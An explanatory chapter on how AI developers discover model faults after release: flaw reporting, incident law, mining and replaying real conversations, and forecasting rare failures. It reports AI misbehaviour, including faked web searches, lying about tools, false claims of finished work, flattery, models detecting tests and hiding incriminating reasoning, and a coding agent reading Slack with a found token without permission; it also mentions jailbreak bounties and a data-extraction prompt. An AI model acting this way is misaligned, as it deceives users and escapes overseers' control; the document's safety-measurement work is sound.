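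Companies have since offered bounties for some failures of the models themselves, usually with a specific target. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. A clear target makes it easy to decide who has won. But there was no prize for showing that a chatbot gives worse answers to deaf people, a failure that is harder to define and may take hundreds of conversations to prove.

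Researchers also report flaws without being paid. In 2023 a team found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word forever, sometimes produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing, as security researchers often do.

Reporting flaws in AI systems can go wrong in several ways. A company may have a contact address for reporting security holes but none for biased or dangerous replies. Its terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak risks losing their account or facing legal action. A prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on other companies' models too, and their developers may not learn of it until it is public.

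In 2025 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and a large group of colleagues proposed remedies for these problems. Researchers would use a standard form to record the system and its version, what happened, how to reproduce it and which policy it seemed to break. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw and give researchers a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban anyone who tests in good faith and follows published rules. A central body would pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw.

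One objection is that a safe harbour could give cover to people who want to misuse a model. Clear rules would reduce this risk, such as requiring researchers to stop once they have proved a flaw and to keep dangerous details private. Another objection is that companies would receive many poor reports, a lot of them written by AI. A standard form would make these quicker to sort, though somebody would still have to reproduce the serious ones. A safe harbour also can't protect researchers from prosecution, because a company can agree not to sue but can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case.

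The proposal would mainly help people with the skill and time to document a flaw. An ordinary user who received frightening medical advice is unlikely to know the model's version or be able to reproduce the reply. A developer could fill in those details automatically from the conversation and ask the user only what happened and what harm it did.

### Complaints, news stories and lawsuits

People write to customer support when they want something, such as a refund or access to a locked account, so support agents hear from users who would never bother to rate a reply. But agents usually have to close cases quickly, and a complaint about harmful advice may not fit any of their categories. A developer needs a separate route for these complaints to reach safety staff, and should record them even when the agent has calmed the customer down.

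Public incident databases collect cases from many companies. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories that volunteers submit and editors check. A developer can use it to avoid repeating a competitor's mistake. However, developers can't tell how common a harm is from the number of entries, because journalists prefer new and dramatic cases. For example, chatbots inventing legal precedents probably stopped being news after hundreds of cases.

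Journalists speak to families, doctors and former employees, and follow people after their conversations with an AI have ended, so they can find problems that a company's own channels miss. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 mental health crises this way. Someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to give a response a thumbs-down, but a relative may contact a newspaper.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that journalists could not obtain. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would add parental controls. The timing suggests that the case sped up the decision, although the company may already have been working on the controls. Lawsuits are a poor way to discover faults because somebody has usually suffered serious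 harm first. Settlements can also keep the evidence secret from other developers.

### What the law requires

Most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary in early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a few governments had begun to turn parts of it into law. The European Union and California require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the authorities.

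Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models classed as a systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. A similar duty for systems classed as high-risk under the Act, such as software that screens job applicants, does not yet apply in practice.

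Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice have 10 days to report a death and 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. The code also suggests that they check news stories, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for users to report incidents.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers a narrower set of events. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injuries caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over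 a billion dollars of damage. If a teenager became ill after following a chatbot's dieting advice, the case would almost certainly not qualify, though it could under the EU's rules if the harm was serious and the model had contributed to it.

California's law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. In the EU, anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. These reports go to government bodies, and neither law requires developers to offer users a complaints channel, read their complaints or answer them. The reporting deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that makes it hard for users to complain may have less to report.

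## Analysing and replaying real conversations

Users can't report an error they haven't noticed, but the conversation may still contain evidence of it. Production conversations, the exchanges between a released system and its users, include wrong answers, broken promises and bad advice that nobody complained about. Developers search them for faults in the models people already use. OpenAI also replays the openings of old conversations and has unreleased models respond, to forecast how often those models will misbehave after launch.

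### Searching millions of conversations

A developer first has to decide which conversations it may use. OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT include only users whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. That setting is on by default for personal accounts, so many of these users have probably never thought about it, and the partners, bosses and friends they write about had no choice.

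A program then removes account details and other information that could identify someone. This protects users but can distort the results. In replayed conversations, GPT-5.5 seemed to present made-up facts as true more often than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that removing identifying details might have caused false alarms. For example, the model might note in its reasoning that a placeholder isn't a real name and then use it anyway.

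A random sample of conversations is best for measuring how common a fault is, but a developer looking for unfamiliar faults will find them sooner by starting with conversations that show signs of trouble, such as an angry message or a question the user asks three times.

AI judges read the chosen conversations because there are far too many for staff to read. Each judge follows written instructions and returns a label, a severity score and often a quotation as evidence. A language model then groups similar findings so staff can see, for example, that 400 users waited for work the chatbot had promised but never started.

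At the end, people usually check only some of the results. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on its employees' coding sessions, it grouped the flagged sessions by what the user was doing and what the model did wrong. After human review, these groups covered 86.4 per cent of the flags. In some groups, the model treated existing work as its own, or started changing things when the user had only asked a question.

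OpenAI's reviewers mainly read sessions that the judge rates 3 or 4 on a severity scale from 0 to 4. To test how the judge would handle a new kind of fault, the company removed the known kinds from the judge's instructions one at a time. The judge still gave 95 per cent of the severity-3 cases at least a 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. A serious fault of an unfamiliar kind could therefore easily be among the cases that reviewers seldom read. OpenAI said it was developing extra stages to find unusual cases with low scores.

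### When the user's mood gets worse

A user who becomes more upset during a conversation may be reacting to something the AI did wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched past ChatGPT conversations for such users. AI judges looked for a worsening mood, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain it. They had no list of faults to look for. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec.

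In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request didn't make clear whether the macro should clear cells in particular columns or remove whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran the macro and, surprised and annoyed, reported that it had deleted all their data.

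A reviewer who saw only the request and the code could easily have approved the code, because it did one of the things the user might have meant. The problem became visible only in the user's next message. A thumbs-down would have recorded the user's annoyance, but most users never give one.

In one of the less dramatic findings, ChatGPT insisted that there had been no recent earthquake near a user who had just felt one. In another, it ended eight replies in a row by offering to do something instead of doing it. The judges caught one possible scam partly by luck. A user wanted help rewriting a message that begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and the judges flagged the conversation because they mistook the pleading in the draft for the user's own distress.

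A doubled breach rate makes conversations in which users' moods worsen useful for discovering faults, but most faults occur in other conversations. Suppose that moods worsen in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and that 2 per cent of these contain a breach, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. The 5,000 will contain 100 breaches and the other 95,000 will contain 950, so a developer who read only the first group would miss about nine breaches in ten. The developer would also miss most flattery, because people tend to enjoy it. Sheahan says that OpenAI doesn't optimise for users' mood, which is wise, because a model trained to keep people cheerful would probably learn to flatter them.

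OpenAI checked the judges against human experts, who had rated a set of conversations from 0 (no fault) to 7. Newer models' ratings were closer to the experts', with GPT-5 the closest, then o3, then o1. GPT-5 also did best at finding real faults without raising false alarms. The judges' findings matched what people already knew about OpenAI's models, such as that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. That is reassuring, but Sheahan doesn't report how many faults OpenAI first learned about from this search, which would be a better measure of its value.

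### Clio and the work that followed it

Anthropic designed an earlier system, Clio, so that its analysts would not have to read users' conversations. The company described it in December 2024. Claude summarised each conversation without names or other private details, and a program grouped the summaries by meaning. Claude then gave each group a title and a description, and arranged the groups under broader topics. Clio discarded groups that were too small, because a description of three people's conversations might identify one of them.

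Grouping conversations can expose misuse that no single conversation would. Anthropic found a network of accounts using nearly identical prompts to write spam meant to push websites up the search results, though each request looked harmless by itself.

Anthropic has since built other studies on this approach. Its Economic Index, which began in February 2025, matches conversations to the tasks that make up different jobs. Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment also used privacy-preserving methods, but to find particular harms instead of topics. Searching for harms matters for safety because a summary includes only what its instructions specify. "The user wants help with a spreadsheet macro" is a fair summary of the Excel conversation, but it omits the lost data.

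### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Past conversations show what the current model has done. A developer about to release a new one wants to know what it will do, and OpenAI tries to find out with deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the method in five steps:

1. **Keep the opening.** Staff pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep everything up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
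2. **Regenerate the next answer.** The unreleased model replies to that message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. **Audit the answers.** An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the measurement.** Staff add any new kinds to the list, fix the AI judge's instructions for each kind, and count how often each occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast.
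5. **Compare after release.** The same judges, with the same instructions, read real conversations with the new model.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a dispute with their landlord. A replay might keep the conversation up to the third question and have GPT-5.4 write a new answer, which the user never sees. If a team uses replays to forecast how often a model's answers will have faults, it needs to freeze the instructions for the judge that grades them before release. A stricter judge finds more faults, so a team that could adjust its judge after release could make almost any forecast look right.

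Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. The judges looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

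The only new fault for the audit to find in this period was calculator hacking, the fake web search mentioned earlier, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found it when they later replayed conversations with that model, so the audit would have revealed it to OpenAI before release. They call this limited evidence because it is a single success with a fairly common fault.

OpenAI already uses replays in its release process. Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056 per cent of the model's replies might break its harassment policy. This figure excludes the effect of OpenAI's other safeguards, which the company expected to lower the rate in practice. OpenAI also warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

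### How often the forecasts were right

The easiest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with "challenging prompts", a stored set of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The stored prompts covered only nine kinds of forbidden content, which gave 27 cases to compare over three changes of model.

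| Cases counted | Deployment simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine kinds of forbidden content, where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 right (92%) | 7 of 13 right (54%) |
| The same nine kinds, including smaller changes | 20 of 27 right (74%) | 16 of 27 right (59%) |
| All 20 kinds of misbehaviour, where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 84% right | Not available |

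The 92 per cent is the figure people quote. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives it in its opening summary without either condition, so a reader could mistake it for the method's accuracy on every kind of fault.

The gap between 12 and 7 correct predictions also depends on how the researchers treated extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the stored extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong all three times. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the stored prompts in 7 of 10. Marking down a test that can't detect a change is fair, but extremism was so rare that the actual changes were calculated from very few conversations. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 is about four conversations in a sample of 200,000.

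Forecasting the actual rate is harder. Across 60 combinations of fault and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some faults are always common and others always rare, and any method that took this into account would score well. A more demanding test is whether deployment simulation forecasts rates more accurately than assuming each fault will be as common as in the last release.

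The simulation failed this test, which the researchers had registered in advance for GPT-5.4. Its estimate was closer than the previous release's rate for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

The score measures how improbable the real outcome was under each forecast. If the forecast rate is *p* and the judge finds *K* cases in *N* conversations, then

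loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*.

A lower loss is better, and common faults count for much more than rare ones. Three faults largely decided the result:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

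The simulation predicted lying about tools well and fabricated facts badly, and these two results almost cancelled out. The other 17 faults made little difference, so calculator hacking decided the overall result. Calculator hacking was forecast to fall to less than a sixth of its previous rate, but it more than tripled. OpenAI would have caught this fault before GPT-5.1 but would then have been wrong about its frequency in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

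They also point out that the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did for 8 of the 11 faults whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer. But selecting faults because their frequency changed puts the previous rate at a disadvantage, since using it as a forecast assumes no change. Before release, the developer has only the simulation's forecast to indicate which rates will change. In the published figures, eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those cases.

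A developer can do better by also replaying the old model and comparing the two simulated rates, because a bias that affects both models equally will cancel out. The direction forecasts in the first table use this comparison.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The team later found two mistakes, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. One was a rate for GPT-5.2 that someone had copied as 74 instead of 267.7.

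After these corrections, the simulation still predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). The researchers say this no longer counts as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The original forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not significantly beat either alternative. The team deserves credit for publishing all of these results, but a sceptic can fairly ask for another success with unrevised forecasts.

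### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people talk to the new model about different things or in a different way. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running a second replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own real conversations. The openings were then the right ones, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the replay environment. The effect of changed openings is the difference between the two replays:

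forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ second replay) × (second replay ÷ real rate).

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changed openings, and the second measures the effect of the environment. If old openings halve the estimate and an unrealistic environment doubles it, the two errors will cancel and the forecast will look perfect, but it may fail badly next time.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software used in the live product. They have since fixed it. If they are right, forecasts for later models should be clearly better. OpenAI can check this by publishing the same comparison for each release.

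Changes in how conversations opened were a smaller problem, and using more recent conversations may reduce it further. For the typical fault, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than it changed between successive models. Users' habits may not be the cause, because OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during those weeks. Whatever the cause, a forecast based on last month's conversations is probably safer than one based on the last six months'.

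### Whether the model can tell

A model has fewer clues that it is being tested when the test starts with the opening of a real conversation. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 label conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

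Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of conversations from purpose-built alignment tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight in general appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 per cent of test conversations. For each measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

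These results come from chat conversations with GPT-5.2, and later evidence from coding agents is less reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76 per cent, but those sessions came from a mixture of models, so comparing them with the replays is inexact. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two replays, in which Astra either noticed the replay more often than Sol or mentioned it more often.

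### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because what it does next depends on the files and websites it finds. A coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the files have changed by the time of the replay. The developer also can't simply connect an unreleased model to live systems, since it might delete or leak something.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model could read the original session, so that the same command could produce the same result. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up how tools had responded in other sessions, and use some network services with read-only access.

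To check how realistic the replays were, the researchers showed an AI judge the real and replayed endings of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the replay for the real ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra help, and 49.5 per cent of the time with all four kinds, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When the replay used the same model as the original session, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. This is better evidence of realism than the judge's mistakes, because the judge may be bad at telling the two apart.

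The replays have since scored lower on realism. In the September test with GPT-6 Astra, the judge picked the replayed version 42.6 per cent of the time. The judge was a newer model and may be better at spotting replays, or Astra's sessions may be harder to imitate.

In this test, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, a difference much too large to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user wanted to know why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the secret token of a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, without asking permission. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, although it received fewer overall.

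Part of the improvement may not be real, because OpenAI's judge relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. OpenAI also repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown signs of evaluation awareness, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that the awareness the models expressed explains the improvement, but it can't rule out an effect from awareness they didn't express.

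### A public substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use the public WildChat collection. Its creators gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free ChatGPT access to people who explicitly agreed to the release of their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the real rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

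The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65. Ninety-five per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, the prediction might be anywhere between 1 and 110. That is accurate enough to separate common faults from very rare ones, but not to make much finer distinctions.

Part of that correlation again arises because some faults are always common, so Sheahan and Carroll took one fault at a time and checked whether the five models ranked in the same order with WildChat as in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at about the real rate with WildChat, although nobody in 2023 could have seen a model do it. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a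 given fault, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

WildChat gave much less accurate estimates for six faults connected with agents and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. This ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across eight kinds of misalignment that include all six, and a few extreme cases may have inflated it. A second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, also showed significantly larger errors for the six, so the weakness is real even if its size is uncertain. One would expect it, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting.

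Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty rose much more, roughly tripling, presumably because the judge could no longer see signs of uncertainty in the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll then used the openings of 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

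That agreement is surprising, because Petri generates elaborate scenarios to provoke rare and dangerous behaviour, while WildChat is full of everyday questions. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failings, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking reveals much about dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is correct. Separate rankings for Petri's most serious categories would help settle the question.

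They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The scores also match those reported by Anthropic's researchers, which is more reassuring, though a judge from a third company would be better still.

### Conversations that the analysis leaves out

OpenAI's main study excluded people who had opted out, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, companies that use the models through the API, and users of Codex, its coding agent. It also excluded Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history, and any conversation with an attached file.

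These gaps are unlikely to be random. People may choose a Temporary Chat for the questions that embarrass or frighten them most. Someone who wants to understand a blood test or a tenancy agreement will often upload it. A nurse using a hospital's own assistant would probably reach the model through the API. The comparison after release used the same filters, so even a perfect score would show only that the method works for the conversations it includes. OpenAI could extend the method to attachments by improving its software. It would need permission to include the other groups, and a business customer might agree in return for a report on the failures its own users encountered.

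A replay also ends with the new model's first answer, so the user can't react to it. If the new model is more flattering, the judge sees only one flattering reply, not the tenth in a row or the decision the user makes afterwards. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the new one may imitate their tone. One would expect encouragement of emotional dependence to build up over several replies, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 32.1. This underestimate may have another cause, though, since unrealistic replay conditions explained most of the large errors.

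In early experiments, Williams and colleagues continued the conversation for several turns, but the estimates did not noticeably improve. Such a test requires simulating the user's replies, and a simulated user that is too patient and polite could easily hide the problem.

Using the same AI judge before and after release creates another blind spot. If the judge doesn't flag replies that patronise deaf people, both the forecast and the later count will be zero, and the forecast will look accurate. Members of the affected community could label a sample of the same conversations, but OpenAI would first have to get users' consent to share the conversations or rewrite them so that nobody could recognise the people involved.

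Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. The company registered its forecasts publicly, so outsiders can check that it did not change them later, but they have to trust its account of what happened after release. An outsider could not have found the miscopied rate for GPT-5.2. Publishing the conversations would seriously breach users' privacy. OpenAI has promised to embed outside evaluators, and a better solution is to let them run their own judges on the data and publish only the rates.

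## How much of what users know reaches the developer

A developer that combines all these methods may still not know how much it has missed. But it can sometimes estimate how many faults remain, or how common a failure could be without having appeared in a sample.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer examines *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of a particular failure. If the failure's true rate is *p* and the conversations are independent of one another, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make the result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

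(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. This is the rule of three.

After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, or 0.003 per cent. For a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day, that limit allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to lower the limit to one a day. Sheahan and Carroll used the same arithmetic when they replayed about 100,000 public conversations. A fault with a true rate of 0.003 per cent had a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in that replay.

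The limit rises if the AI judge misses failures. If it catches only half of them, 100,000 conversations provide as much evidence as 50,000 would with a perfect judge, so the limit doubles to 600 failures a day. The limit on the failure rate is also much higher for small groups. If 2 per cent of conversations come from people who use screen readers, the sample contains about 2,000 of their conversations, and the limit for them is 0.15 per cent. All 300 possible daily failures could fall on this group without contradicting the clean sample.

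A developer that searches for many kinds of failure should expect to miss some. If each of 20 kinds occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations, each has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing among 100,000 conversations, so the developer will miss one of the 20 on average.

The rule of three applies only to a random sample of real use. A red team that holds 2,400 conversations without a failure can't claim an upper limit of 3 in 2,400 on the failure rate in public use, because its testers chose what to ask.

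### Estimating how many faults remain

The rule of three covers one known kind of failure at a time. To estimate how many different faults remain, a developer can use capture–recapture, a method from biology for counting animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one red team finds 40 faults in a chatbot and another team, working separately, finds 30. Twelve of the faults are on both lists. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the faults there are, and that came to 30 faults, the total must be about 100:

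total ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, about 58 per cent of the estimated total, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. Because these numbers are small, the true total could, through chance alone, be anywhere between about 65 and 130.

The calculation assumes that the second team was no more likely to find a fault the first team had found than any other fault. This is usually false, because some faults are obvious and teams tend to have similar training. If both teams had worked from the same published list of attacks, they might have had 20 faults in common instead of 12. The estimated total would fall to 60, and the teams would seem to have found a larger share of the faults, 50 of 60, despite finding fewer than before.

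The estimate leaves out faults that neither team can recognise. If the chatbot has another 50 faults that only a deaf person would notice, and neither team has a deaf tester, the estimate is still 100. Developers should therefore treat it as a minimum unless the teams deliberately divided up the work. Teams that divide the work find few of the same faults, which makes the estimate too high. If one team tested mainly in English and the other mainly in Spanish, they might find only four of the same faults, and the formula would give 300.

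A developer can reduce the problem of shared blind spots by comparing very different sources, such as a red team's findings and a community group's. It also has to decide when two reports describe the same fault. If staff count all condescending replies as one fault, the overlap will be larger and the estimate lower than if they count condescension towards deaf people and condescension towards teenagers separately. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the 42 missing faults are.

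### Forecasting failures that have not appeared yet

In a test with no failures, every conversation counts as a pass, but some come much closer to failure than others. A model may refuse one dangerous request every time and comply with another once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses these differences to forecast failures that a small test would miss.

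They start by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a specified behaviour. They can do this by sending the query many times, or by calculating from the model's own word probabilities how likely it is to write a particular sentence. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The researchers found that, for the riskiest queries,

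−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* ÷ *n*ᵏ,

where the ten riskiest queries determine the constants *c* and *k*.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing instructions for a weapon, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce the instructions about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could forecast this from 1,000 queries, even if none of them had ever produced the instructions.

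To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small sets of these requests and checked them against larger sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer, compared with 72 per cent across all the set sizes and models they tried. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the riskiest.

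Small risks can also add up. If 100,000 users each send a query with a one in 100,000 chance of producing the instructions, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one user will get them. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk can be high even when no single query works reliably.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sent each query at least 100 times and counted any reply that contained a telltale word. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. The tests used models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now old, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model.

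The method depends on future queries resembling those in the test, but real attackers change their tactics when one fails. The researchers checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, whereas a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many. Sending every query hundreds of times is also expensive. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduce the expense with importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate to account for this. According to the forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

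### The case that nobody can gather this knowledge

All these calculations require a developer to say what counts as a failure and to have conversations in which to look for it. An older argument suggests that much of what users know will never reach the developer in a form it can use. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) against central planning of the economy, and Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, applies it to software companies. With two later ideas added, the case against relying on a developer's own tests has five premises:

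1. Whether a system helps or harms people depends on facts scattered among millions of them, and nobody has all of these facts.
2. Many of the facts concern a particular time and place, such as which medicines a patient took this morning, and they change before a central authority can act on them.
3. Some of the knowledge is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, as when they recognise a face without being able to say how.
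4. Even knowledge that people could put into words may be costly to pass on. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, called such information "sticky".
5. In a market, prices carry some of this knowledge without anyone having to explain it. Harm from software has no equivalent signal.

If all five are true, a developer can't learn enough before release to know that a system will be safe for everyone.

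Hayek's own example was tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Like prices, thumbs ratings combine millions of separate experiences into one number. But while a manufacturer who wastes expensive tin loses money, a user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up suffers no immediate harm and may not connect the answer with any harm it does them later.

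Knowledge can also reach a company without affecting its decisions. Gogoll imagines an insurer whose software converts addresses into map locations. An engineer knows that this brings neighbourhood demographics into the risk scores, but sees it as a routine technical improvement rather than a possible source of discrimination. In other cases, an engineer sees the problem, but colleagues discount the warning because they don't regard ethics as the engineer's area. Gogoll's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens, but OpenAI's experience with sycophancy in April 2025 was similar.

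### What a developer can manage without knowing

Hayek was arguing against planners who wanted to run a whole economy, and a developer needs to know much less than they did. For example, if a chatbot is supposed to ask patients about allergies before recommending a medicine, the developer only needs to know how often it fails to ask, not what each patient is allergic to. Von Hippel's work similarly suggests giving users tools to solve problems they understand better than the company does. A blind user who can permanently set a chatbot to describe images in a certain way doesn't have to explain to the developer why it helps.

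Conversations also contain much that users never report, such as an angry message from someone whose spreadsheet macro has just deleted their data. The central planners Hayek described had no comparable record and couldn't have read one. AI judges can search millions of conversations, and developers can estimate failure rates from the results.
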